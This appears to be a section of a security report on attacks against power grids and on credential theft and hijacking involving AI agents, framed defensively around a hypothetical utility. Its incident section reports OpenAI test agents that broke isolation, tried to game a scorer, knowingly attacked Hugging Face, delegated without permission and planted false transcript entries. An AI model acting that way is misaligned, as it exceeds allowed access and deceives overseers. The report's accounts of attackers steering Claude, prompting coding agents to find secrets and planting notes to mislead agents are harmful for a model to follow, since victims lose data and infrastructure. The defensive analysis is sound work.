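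A much smaller attack can overload power lines. When demand rises, generators produce more, and physics determines which lines carry the extra power. If a line overloads and disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may then fail too. Soltan and colleagues simulated this using public data for the Polish grid. With the data for summer 2008, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. With the data for summer 2004, when more lines had spare capacity, the same percentage rise caused one line failure and no outage.

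Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. Working with the operator of a large, unnamed North American grid, they used a model of that grid with more than 5,000 buses. Their simulation included load shedding. It also gave overloaded lines a realistic delay before disconnecting, whereas Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rating.

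| Study and grid | Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, nine buses | Up about 30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2008 | Up 1% | 210,000 | 86% of demand cut off |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2004 | Up 10% | 1.8 million | 46% of demand cut off |
| Huang and colleagues, over 5,000 buses | Up 1% | 822,000 | No protection needed to act |
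| Huang and colleagues, same grid | Up 10% | 8.2 million | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues, same grid | Up 30% | 24 million | Load shedding cuts 25%, and parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
| Huang and colleagues, same grid | Down 30% | 24 million | 25% of generation disconnects, then the frequency recovers |

The clearest evidence for the reply is Huang and colleagues' rerun of the nine-bus model with a 15% increase. All the generators disconnected without load shedding, but every generator stayed on when relays shed 15% of demand. Soltan and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not fully model such protections and that their cascades might be a worst case.

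Huang and colleagues also doubt the Polish result. Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. They suspect that the grid in the Polish data didn't meet the N-1 rule. Soltan and colleagues argued that the rule offers limited protection because extra demand changes the flows on power lines differently than losing a generator does. Huang and colleagues accept that the flows differ, but think a 1% rise spread across a whole grid is unlikely to overload its lines.

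That seems right for an evenly spread attack, which is the only kind they simulated. It doesn't show what happens when an attacker raises demand in some places and lowers it in others. In the Polish simulation for 2008, shifting demand this way took only about 80,000 devices and left the total almost unchanged, but it led to the loss of 85% of demand. The realistic line delays might well have reduced that loss, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. A later paper, *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks*, proposes methods for setting generators' output in advance so that such attacks don't immediately overload any line.

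Load shedding can prevent a blackout but still leave many people without power. In the grid that Huang and colleagues studied, shedding 5% of demand cuts off about 4 GW. Their results also depend on the protections working, and they note that incorrectly configured devices have contributed to real blackouts. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) points out that load shedding and frequency control depend on communication networks. An intruder in those networks might therefore be able to weaken the protections as well as cause the disturbance.

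### Solar panels, batteries and chargers

Hui and colleagues analyzed a year of market data from an Australian state and found that its grid was most exposed around midday. At those times, rooftop solar supplied up to 75% of demand, few conventional generators were spinning, and the reserves were sized for the failure of a conventional generator.

At 11 am on 9 December 2023, for example, rooftop solar was producing 1.93 GW and the grid had 0.22 GW of reserves for raising frequency. In the simulation, switching off 0.24 GW of solar, about an eighth of that output, lowered the frequency to the load-shedding threshold in 4.4 seconds. At other vulnerable moments, reaching the threshold took up to 8.5 seconds. The study stops at the threshold and doesn't model a blackout.

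The result is sensitive to details because the simulated attacks exceeded the reserves by only 10%. In the December case, the shortfall after the reserves had fully responded was about 0.02 GW, less than 1% of demand. Many motors draw less power as the frequency falls, but the study's equations omit this effect. It might stop the fall before any load shedding, although a somewhat larger attack would overcome it. Hui and colleagues warn that the inertia contributed by customers' equipment is hard to estimate.

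A bank of cloud over Western Australia in March 2021 shows how much the speed of a power loss matters. It cut rooftop solar output by around 300 MW, more than the simulated attacks removed, but this happened over a few minutes and the frequency fell only to 49.5 Hz. An attacker could switch off the same amount in a second.

In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) tested sudden increases in demand on a model of Great Britain's grid published by its operator. They looked for the smallest attack that would lower the frequency to 48.8 Hz, where British load shedding begins. The model has 36 zones and about 40 GW of demand, and the main attacks took place in a zone near London.

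| Fast-responding batteries | Extra demand that triggers load shedding |
|---|---|
| None | 1,027 MW |
| 400 MW | 1,431 MW |
| 500 MW | 1,541 MW |
| 600 MW | 1,633 MW |

If each vehicle charger drew 7 kW, the attack would require about 147,000 chargers on the grid without batteries and about 220,000 on the grid with 500 MW of batteries. The second figure is closer to present conditions because batteries are now Britain's main source of fast reserve.

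These attacks took longer to reach the threshold than the formula for the first seconds suggests, because the generators and any batteries counteracted them. The smallest successful attack took 108 seconds without batteries and 28 seconds against 500 MW of batteries. An operator might notice a problem in that time, but would struggle to identify 220,000 chargers as the cause and stop them.

When the devices were slowed so that the 1,541 MW increase arrived in three steps over five seconds, the frequency took 85 seconds to reach the threshold instead of 28. A smaller attack of 881 MW took the frequency just outside its normal range when it came all at once, but not when the devices were slowed. Maksud and Lakshminarayana therefore suggest building delays into smart devices. The delay would protect the grid regardless of who sent the command, as long as the attacker couldn't remove it.

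Dividing the network that controls the chargers can also limit the damage, because one intrusion then reaches only some of them. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which this cut worst-case load shedding by up to 50%. It also notes that an attack too small to overwhelm a country's reserves could still overload lines and transformers. A few thousand chargers in one district could therefore put Eastmere's Mill Lane transformer at risk, even if the national frequency barely moved.

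An attacker may need less power if the devices respond to the grid's movements. In a simulation in *From Balance to Breach* (2025), the attacker first disturbed the frequency, then changed consumption in the same direction as the battery correcting it, presumably so that the correction overshot. Changes equal to 15% of the battery's maximum power made the frequency swing rapidly between values outside its normal range. But that range was only 0.1 Hz either side of nominal, so the result is far from a blackout. *Targeted Power System Frequency Attack via the Selection of Maliciously Controlled Inverters* (Zou, Ashebo and Molzahn, 2026) shows how an attacker with perfect knowledge of the grid's state could also pick the inverters best placed to destabilise particular generators.

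### What the attacker must already control

The studies that state their assumptions take the attacker's control of the devices as given. Soltan and colleagues, and Maksud and Lakshminarayana, assume the devices are already compromised. Huang and colleagues assume full and unlimited control, with every device acting at the same instant. The simulations can therefore show what a given number of devices would do, but not how likely anyone is to gain control of that many.

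Soltan and colleagues cite the Mirai network as a precedent. It grew to about 600,000 hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices within months, helped by easily guessed default passwords. An attack on a grid is harder because the devices must all be connected to that grid and draw or supply a lot of power.

An attacker may not need to break into devices one by one, because many of them take commands from a supplier's cloud service. Hui and colleagues report that a flaw in one such service, Solarman, could have let attackers generate authorization tokens for any account and control its inverters remotely. They also list products with passwords built into the software. The largest inverter brand had 23% of the Australian market in 2022, and the simulated attack in December needed about an eighth of the solar power being produced. If the brand had a similar share of the state's working inverters,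 access to that company's systems could have been enough to carry out the attack.

These weaknesses allow impersonation, which identity controls address. A device is much harder to take over with a guessed password or a forged token if it accepts only commands signed for it by a registered controller. Separate credentials for each group of chargers would also limit how many chargers an attacker could control with one stolen key.

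Identity controls don't stop a genuine controller from sending harmful commands. Suppose Eastmere adds an agent that manages 20,000 customers' chargers, each drawing 7 kW. An attacker who hijacks the agent can change demand by 140 MW with valid credentials, and falsified measurements could lead an uncompromised agent to make the same change. Authorization would have to limit how much demand the agent can change, as well as check its identity. If a gate limited the agent to 5 MW a minute, a 140 MW change would take 28 minutes, long enough for people to respond.

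The gate would have to apply that limit to all Eastmere's agents together, or an attacker with several identities could stay under the limit with each one. The limit would also slow a legitimate emergency cut in demand. Eastmere could let the chargers reduce their own load when they measure a low frequency, without a command from the agent.

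## Reported incidents involving stolen credentials and hijacked agents

The simulated attacks on heaters, chargers and inverters all assume the attacker already controls the devices. Investigators of real attacks have had to work out how the attacker gained control, and almost every case involved a working password or token.

### Default passwords at Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, cyberattacks in Poland hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, part of Poland's national system for handling cyber incidents, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* attributes all of the attacks to one attacker, who made no ransom demand and seems to have wanted only to destroy. The attacks did not depend on AI agents.

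At each farm, the attacker targeted the substation that connects it to the grid. These substations usually have no staff, and the grid operator monitors and controls them remotely. The firewall at each one let maintenance workers log in over the internet with only a password. CERT Polska could not establish how the attacker got past the firewalls, because the attacker reset them to factory settings and no complete logs survived. Some of the firewalls had for long periods had flaws that would have let an outsider run programs on them. The investigators also found that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. One stolen password could therefore have given access to many farms, but nobody has shown that this happened.

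What the attacker did next is clearer.

| Equipment | How the attacker got in | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi controllers, at most of the farms | An account named "Default", with its default password | Installed corrupted software that made the controller restart endlessly |
| Mikronika controllers | Default password to an account with full control | Ran a command to delete every file |
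| Protective relays, in two cases | Built-in account with a default password | Deleted files the relay needs to run |
| Computers that display the substation's status, in some cases | Default administrator password | Ran a program that destroys data |
| Moxa units that link older equipment to the network, at every farm | Default login | Reset them, changed the password and gave them an unreachable address |

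This is impersonation in its simplest form, because the equipment could not distinguish a maintenance engineer from a saboteur who knew the default password. When a display computer had a different administrator password, the attacker tried to break the password, failed, and did not damage the computer. CERT Polska doesn't say how many computers this applied to, but few incidents allow such a close comparison between machines of the same type targeted by the same attacker.

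Better identity checks on the software might have helped less. Newer versions of the Hitachi controller can refuse software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, but the farms that had this feature had not switched it on, and a known flaw would have let the attacker bypass it anyway.

The farms continued to generate electricity throughout, but the grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska believes that the attacker had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

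At the large heat and power plant, the attacker logged in through remote-access accounts that again did not require a second proof of identity. For some users, the firewall also stored the password to the next computer, so anyone who got into the account could reach that computer without knowing its password. The attacker eventually gained administrator rights over the office network and started a data-destroying program on more than 100 machines. Security software that monitored program behavior halted it after it began to alter decoy files, which no legitimate program should touch. Another identity check would probably have let the program run, because by then the attacker held genuine accounts with extensive privileges.

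The only trace of AI in this investigation is in the data-destroying program used against the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one of the program's functions, because the function contains nonsensical comments and a supposed shortcut that made it slower. The attacker also installed a script on the company's firewall to collect a privileged user's password every week, so changing the password would not have kept the attacker out for long.

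### A turbine stopped from a wind farm

A second, smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, was attacked the same morning. The attacker reached it from one of the wind farms. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska (2026) announced the results in August.

The two sites were connected through a private mobile network, which a grid operator used to communicate with equipment at many sites. In CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the investigators reconstruct the attack in this order:

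1. The attacker entered the wind farm through its firewall and logged in to its mobile router.
2. From the router, the attacker searched the private network and found a controller belonging to the heat and power plant.
3. The controller still had its default administrator password, and it was also connected to the plant's control network.
4. After exploring the plant's network for a week, the attacker switched several industrial controllers into stop mode and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them.

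The steam turbine and its water treatment system stopped. Staff restored the plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. This is the only incident described here in which an attacker is known to have halted a physical process.

The default password was one failure of identity control. Another was that the private network let any connected device contact any other, so devices were trusted simply because they were on the network. CERT Polska asked other organisations with similar networks and found that this arrangement was common in Poland. An agent swarm has the same weakness if its agents accept any message that arrives on the company's internal network.

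The firm that installed the wind farm's router had replaced the default password, but the attacker still got in, either with the new password or through a flaw. The plant's own firewall resisted two rounds of password guessing. In advice carried by MBT Magazine, CISA and the US Department of Energy told operators to change default passwords immediately and to require their suppliers to do so in future.

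### Attackers who bring their own agents

The attacker in the Polish case used scripts to speed up some of the damage. A few months earlier, another group had used AI agents to do most of the work of breaking into its targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes this group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts.

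The group built a swarm from Claude Code. An orchestrator divided each break-in into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and gave them to other agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Nothing in a conversation can prove such a claim, and Claude accepted it long enough for the campaign to start.

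GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by themselves. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the use of stolen credentials to enter further systems. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. People had to review the results because the agents sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work.

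Anthropic describes the theft of information and mentions no attempt to reach control systems, even though chemical manufacturers were among the early targets. Its estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work is hard to verify, because the company could see only what its own model did and didn't name the victims. It is still credible that AI did most of the work, because the campaign at its peak sent several requests a second, too fast for people to direct each step.

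From the victims' side, this was impersonation, since the agents collected credentials inside each network and used them to log in elsewhere. It wasn't hijacking in the sense used here, because the agents belonged to the attackers from the start. Agent IDs would have done little to stop it, because an agent with an employee's stolen password can log in as that employee without identifying itself as an agent.

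An intrusion in Mexico came closer to physical equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models against 11 government organisations and a water utility, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, an industrial security company. Another security company, Gambit Security, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine those about the utility. That material included more than 350 items, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

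Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker entered the office network of the water utility that serves the Monterrey area in January 2026. Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data. The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network and had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude found a server connecting the office network to the systems that monitor and control the water supply, and identified it as a valuable target.

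The server's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords based on information about the utility, and ran an automated login attempt with them. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) confirms that the attempt failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems any other way.

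The attacker controlled office computers but was stopped at a login page by a single password, which is a weak barrier. The controllers in the Polish substations would have accepted a default password, so a similar list drawn up for those models might have opened them. The two cases suggest that AI agents make old weaknesses easier to find more than they create new ones, which is also Dragos' view. Dragos recommends better monitoring inside industrial networks, which it sells, but the Polish plant saved by its decoy files provides some independent support for the advice.

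### Tokens stolen from a chat agent's supplier

Attackers can also steal the credentials a company gives its own agents. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Drift connected to its customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. It used OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another on a customer's behalf without knowing the customer's password.

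An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and developing code, from March to June 2025. Citing an investigation by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, Salesloft said the intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

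*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. A week later, investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read messages in a very small number of accounts.

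The attacker used stolen tokens to pose as Drift and did not have to trick the chat agent. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and they worked for anyone with a copy. The internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues list include rented cloud servers and several exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. If Salesforce had required proof that each request came from Drift's own servers, most of the attacker's requests should have failed. But that might only have delayed the attacker, who was already inside Drift's cloud systems and could have tried to send requests from there.

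Limited permissions contained part of the damage. The stolen email tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not to other email accounts at the same company.

The consequences for infrastructure are indirect, because the attackers stole business data and nothing physical depended on Drift. But a power company could have the same arrangement. If Eastmere Power connected a supplier's agent to its maintenance records, Eastmere would depend on how well the supplier guarded its copy of each token, even if every token were unique, narrow in scope and correctly issued. A single break-in at the supplier could affect all the supplier's customers at once.

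### Malware that put coding agents to work

In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, attackers used a stolen credential to reach developers' computers, then used the AI tools they found there. They targeted Nx, a popular program for assembling and testing software. Its makers distribute it through npm, a public library of software packages, and the library identifies them by a publishing token.

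An automated job at Nx had access to that token. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) traces the theft to a flaw in how the job responded to proposed code changes. The job was therefore a confused deputy, because it had the authority of Nx's developers while an outsider influenced what it did. Snyk reports that on 24 August a malicious change made the job send the token to the attacker's server.

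Two days later, the attackers published infected versions of Nx under its real name. Kurmi (2025) reports that they stayed available for just over five hours. Once a developer had installed one, the malware looked for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked for the AI coding agents Claude, Gemini and Q, and prompted any it found to list files likely to contain secrets. It then uploaded what it found to public pages on GitHub.

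Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack exposed more than 6,700 private code repositories and data from over 1,700 users. It adds that many of the stolen tokens still worked days later, which made the damage worse. Hive Pro is a security vendor summarising the incident, so the figures are less certain than the sequence of events.

The attackers impersonated Nx with a stolen token, then hijacked the developers' own agents. Of all these cases, this one most resembles the hijackings that researchers have staged in laboratories, although it involved individual coding agents rather than a swarm. Hijacking the agents gave the attackers limited extra access, because the malware was already running on the developer's computer and could have opened many of the same files itself. The agents mainly saved the attackers from having to write a good search program. Kurmi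 calls it the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way, while Snyk says it was probably one of the first.

A token that expired within minutes would have given the attackers less time to publish as Nx. The second step is harder to stop with identity controls. If the coding agent had run under a separate account without access to the developer's keys, the malware could not have used the agent to find them, but it could still have searched for them itself.

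### Agents that passed credentials to one another

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and around 700 went on to take part in the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

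No outsider manipulated this group, and none of the three routes explains why the agents began to misbehave. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, and they thought Hugging Face's systems might hold clues. The incident is still evidence about what happens when the members of a large group can share access.

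On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. It posted them to the board, where every other agent could use them. After that, the credentials no longer showed who was using them. The same would happen at Eastmere if one agent pasted its key into a channel the others could read, no matter how carefully the engineers had issued a separate key to each agent.

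Besides using the exposed credentials, the agents exploited a software flaw at Hugging Face and gathered more credentials once inside. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets its users download. It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later said that credentials on four other platforms had also been compromised.

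Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. The participation rate was higher than most of the self-spreading instructions achieved in laboratory tests, and the agents joined without a hidden command. But these agents already shared a goal, so the figure is weak evidence of how a group of agents doing ordinary office work would respond.

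One agent on the board also became an orchestrator. It gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that founded the board handed its work to this orchestrator, which had a larger computing budget, when the founder's budget began to run out. No delegation chain linked the assignments or the handover to a person's permission.

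When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders but still could not tell which AI model was behind them. The intruders used other people's credentials, which pointed to the wrong owner. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own agents were responsible, The Decoder reports.

In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) states that the full extent of the break-in was outside the investigation's scope and that the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators say that no removal affected their conclusions except where they noted it.

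### Why a hijacked control system might not appear in public reports

None of these incidents involved an outsider hijacking a swarm inside an operator's control system. Dragos said in its May 2026 report on the Mexican intrusion that its investigations had not shown attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems. That statement concerns attackers' own agents, so it does not show whether anyone has turned an operator's agents against the operator.

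These reports include no such case, which is only weak evidence that operators' swarms are hard to hijack. The simplest explanation for the absence is that there are few swarms to attack, because most operators, unlike the German mobile network, do not let agents change live equipment.

An operator may also fail to recognise an attack. When the turbine stopped at the second Polish plant, contractors happened to be doing maintenance, and the plant's managers assumed one of them had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the attacks elsewhere that day. If the attacker had struck only this plant, the stoppage might still be recorded as a contractor's error.

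A hijacking would be even easier to mistake for an ordinary fault than an impersonation, which investigators can look for by checking for logins from a strange address or at a strange hour. When the doctored maintenance note leads Eastmere's planner to add switch 22, the log shows the right agent, with a valid certificate, submitting a plan that the operator then signed. Investigators would most naturally conclude that the AI made a mistake. To find the real cause, they would have to know that the planner had read the note and still have a copy of it.

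Evidence often disappears as well. The attacker in the Polish case erased the firewalls' records and damaged the controller used to enter the plant. To get the turbine running again, the plant's staff reset its controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attacker was still in the network. This shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. An operator under pressure to restore service will usually make the same choice, and a misbehaving swarm is just as easy to restart from a clean copy.

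Agents may also be able to tamper with their own records. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained false entries that agents had created on purpose. The false entries that investigators saw were all small tests and easy to spot, and they did not see agents alter the original transcripts afterwards. Relying on a record that a suspect agent could write to would still be unwise.

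The public record also depends on whether victims disclose incidents. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the Drift thefts might have affected. By the following month, only 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many victims kept quiet or were still finding out. Early public accounts can be wrong about the scope of an incident. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, and Google's investigators published that advice but withdrew it two days later.

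If operators recognised one hijacking in five and one in four of those became public, each hijacking would have a 5% chance of being publicly reported. Both figures are invented for illustration. At that rate, the chance that none had been reported would be about 60% after ten hijackings and 8% after fifty. A lack of public reports is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent hijackings, provided the true reporting rate is at least 5%, but it can't rule out a handful.

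Public incidents are also a poor basis for estimating which attacks are common. Anthropic, CERT Polska and Kurmi each describe their case as the first of its kind in some respect, and novelty is a good reason to publish a long report. An intrusion in which someone logs in to a pumping station with a default password and does no damage is unlikely to get that coverage. CERT Polska now urges operators to report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed attacks. Reports from operators that use agents would be much more useful if they included the material the agents had read before the failure.

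## Surveys and internet scans of agent accounts

Incident reports cover only the organisations that attackers reached, so they can't show how many others give their agents shared or permanent credentials. Surveys and internet scans give a better idea. In a survey, security staff describe their own organisation, while a scan counts the agent software that responds to requests from an unknown computer. Both deal mainly with impersonation and missing logins, and reveal little about hijacking and almost nothing about false evidence.

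### Four surveys of security staff

Many of the available figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud computing. Since late 2025 it has published four surveys on agents, each commissioned by a company that sells security products. Strata Identity commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), and Token Security commissioned *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Aembit commissioned the survey that Baron (2026) describes in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. Zenity commissioned the remaining survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance announced.

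| Sponsor, responses and date | Question, as the published findings describe it | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strata, 285, September and October 2025 | Can you reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system? | In all environments 28%, in some 46%, not at all 9%, unsure 16% |
| Strata, same survey | Do you keep a registry of your agents? | In real time 21%, not in real time 32%, planned within a year 32%, none 8%, unsure 9% |
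| Token, 418, January 2026 | How confident are you in your visibility into agents? | Highly confident 68% |
| Token, same survey | In the past year, did you discover an agent or workflow that security or IT had not known about? | Yes 82%, including 41% more than once |
| Aembit, 228, January 2026 | Do you agree that you can trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator? | Strongly 25%, somewhat 44% |
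| Aembit, same survey | How does an agent identify itself when it acts? (Several answers allowed) | Workload identity 52%, shared account 43%, its own identity 36%, a person's identity 31%, unsure 12% |
| Zenity, 445, September and November 2025 | Did you have a security incident involving an agent in the past year? | Yes 47% |

The Strata, Token and Aembit samples consist of IT and security professionals from organisations "of various sizes and locations". The written findings don't include the number who worked for infrastructure operators or separate results for them. Strata says its full report breaks the answers down by industry, but 285 responses across a dozen industries would average about 24 each. Even a random sample of 24 has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points, and these samples were not described as random.

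### How many can trace an agent's actions

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the 28% are organisations that can trace actions back to a human or a system. An organisation that could trace a payment to its billing software but not to a person would still count. Strata's own account of the survey describes the 28% as able to trace actions back to "a human sponsor", which is a stricter test than the survey question set.

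In the Aembit survey, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions. This is higher than the 28% mostly because the two surveys offered different answer choices. The 25% who strongly agreed are close to the 28% who said they could trace actions everywhere, and the 69% who agreed at all are close to the 74% who said they could do so in at least some environments. About a quarter of respondents in each survey therefore claim full traceability and a little under half claim partial traceability, but nobody checked these claims against logs.

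Some respondents may also have been describing plans. In the Strata survey, only 40% of organisations had agents in production and another 31% were running pilots or tests, so the remaining 29% apparently had no agents to trace. Three months later, only 15% of Aembit's respondents said their agents were not used in production. Adoption is unlikely to have grown that fast, so the respondents probably understood the word "agent" differently. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) itself notes confusion over the definition. It also reports that 44% "use or plan to use" static API keys, fixed strings that work for anyone who holds them, but Strata's website omits "or plan to use".

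Baron heads the answers on identity with the statement that most agents borrow an identity, but the percentages count organisations, not agents. A company with 99 properly registered agents and one agent running under an employee's login would select both answers. The figures show that shared and borrowed logins, which would leave Eastmere Power's investigators guessing, are common among organisations, but they don't show what share of agents use them.

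In Aembit's survey, a third of respondents did not know how often their organisation changed its agents' credentials, and another 9% said it rarely or never did. If one of those credentials leaked, a thief might be able to use it for months. The "unsure" answers may be the most reliable in the survey, since people have little reason to pretend not to know about their own systems.

### Confidence and unknown agents

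In Token's survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, and 82% had found one they didn't know about. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, although together they look like self-deception. Simko (2026) calls this a "confidence gap" in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article on Token's website.

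The confidence question is about the present, while the discovery question covers the previous year, so a company that installed a discovery tool in June, found three forgotten agents and registered them has good reason to feel more confident than before. A company that never looked would have found none. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the result under a headline saying that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but those enterprises had already found the agents they reported.

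The number also depends on how many agents a company runs. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of having been set up without the security team's knowledge. A company with 85 agents would then have an 82% chance of having at least one unknown agent, even though its security team would know about 98% of them on average. The question also covered "autonomous workflows", and companies most often found unknown agents or workflows in internal automation or scripting environments, so some of the discoveries may have been fairly simple scripts.

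Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) offers another explanation, that respondents know enough for daily operations but not enough to guarantee that every agent is under control. This difference matters more at a power company than in most offices. Knowing of 98% of the agents is enough to plan a software budget, but at a power company the remaining 2% could include one that can operate a switch.

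### How a sponsor can shape the results

Strata, Token and Aembit each paid for a survey and helped write its questionnaire, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Token sells software that discovers agents, and its survey's best-known finding is about unknown agents. Aembit sells access control for agents, and its survey features agents that borrow identities. The companies' role in writing the questions affects which problems respondents had a chance to report, though it doesn't make the answers false.

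The wording of a question and the answers it offers can also affect survey results. In Aembit's survey, 74% of respondents agreed with the statement "AI agents often receive more access than necessary", most of them only "somewhat". People tend to agree with plausible statements. A question about how many unneeded permissions the last review had removed would have been harder to answer from general impressions. Another question asked what would best help respondents use more agents safely. Of the six options that Baron reports, four concerned identities, logins or the power to revoke them. Only one concerned misuse through prompts, although 81% of the same respondents thought that a manipulated prompt could make an agent reveal credentials.

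Marketing adds to the distortion. Simko writes that one in three enterprises reports financial losses from agent incidents. The underlying figure is 35%, but it seems to cover only the 65% of organisations that had an incident. If so, the share of all enterprises is about 23%. Simko also concludes that identity is the only layer of control that works and that prompt filters act at the wrong layer. The published results can't support that conclusion because they don't compare organisations with and without these controls, and laboratory attacks on correctly identified agents count against it.

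Incident rates also vary between surveys. The Zenity survey found that 47% of organisations had an agent incident in the past year, and the Token survey, a few months later, found 65%. Chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point difference between surveys with more than 400 responses each. Incidents may have become more common, but the surveys may also have reached different people or described an "incident" differently. None of Token's respondents reported an incident without material harm, which is odd because most kinds of security incident include some harmless ones. Respondents may have remembered or counted only the harmful ones.

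### How a scan decides that a server is open

Internet scans contact machines directly, so they don't rely on people's opinions as surveys do. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server offers a list of tools, such as a database search or a command line, and an agent picks from the list. The standard supports logins but doesn't require them.

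Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet, looked for MCP servers in April 2026 and reported the results in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Its scanner contacts an address and sends the greeting an agent would send. If the reply follows the protocol, the scanner requests a list of the tools, data and prompt templates the server offers, and saves the response. A server that used the standard's login system would have rejected the request, so Censys considers a server open if it provides the list. After four days of scanning, it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses. By 6 May the count had passed 21,000, partly because the scan was still finding servers that already existed.

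Censys can't tell how many of the tools work because it never tried to use one, which would have meant breaking into somebody's system. About 90 servers listed tools with names like "run_command". Such a tool would let a stranger control the machine if it did what its name suggests, but it could also ask for its own password or be an empty template. Censys thinks one server that seemed to expose a company's production settings, including many API keys, was most likely a decoy or a test with invented data.

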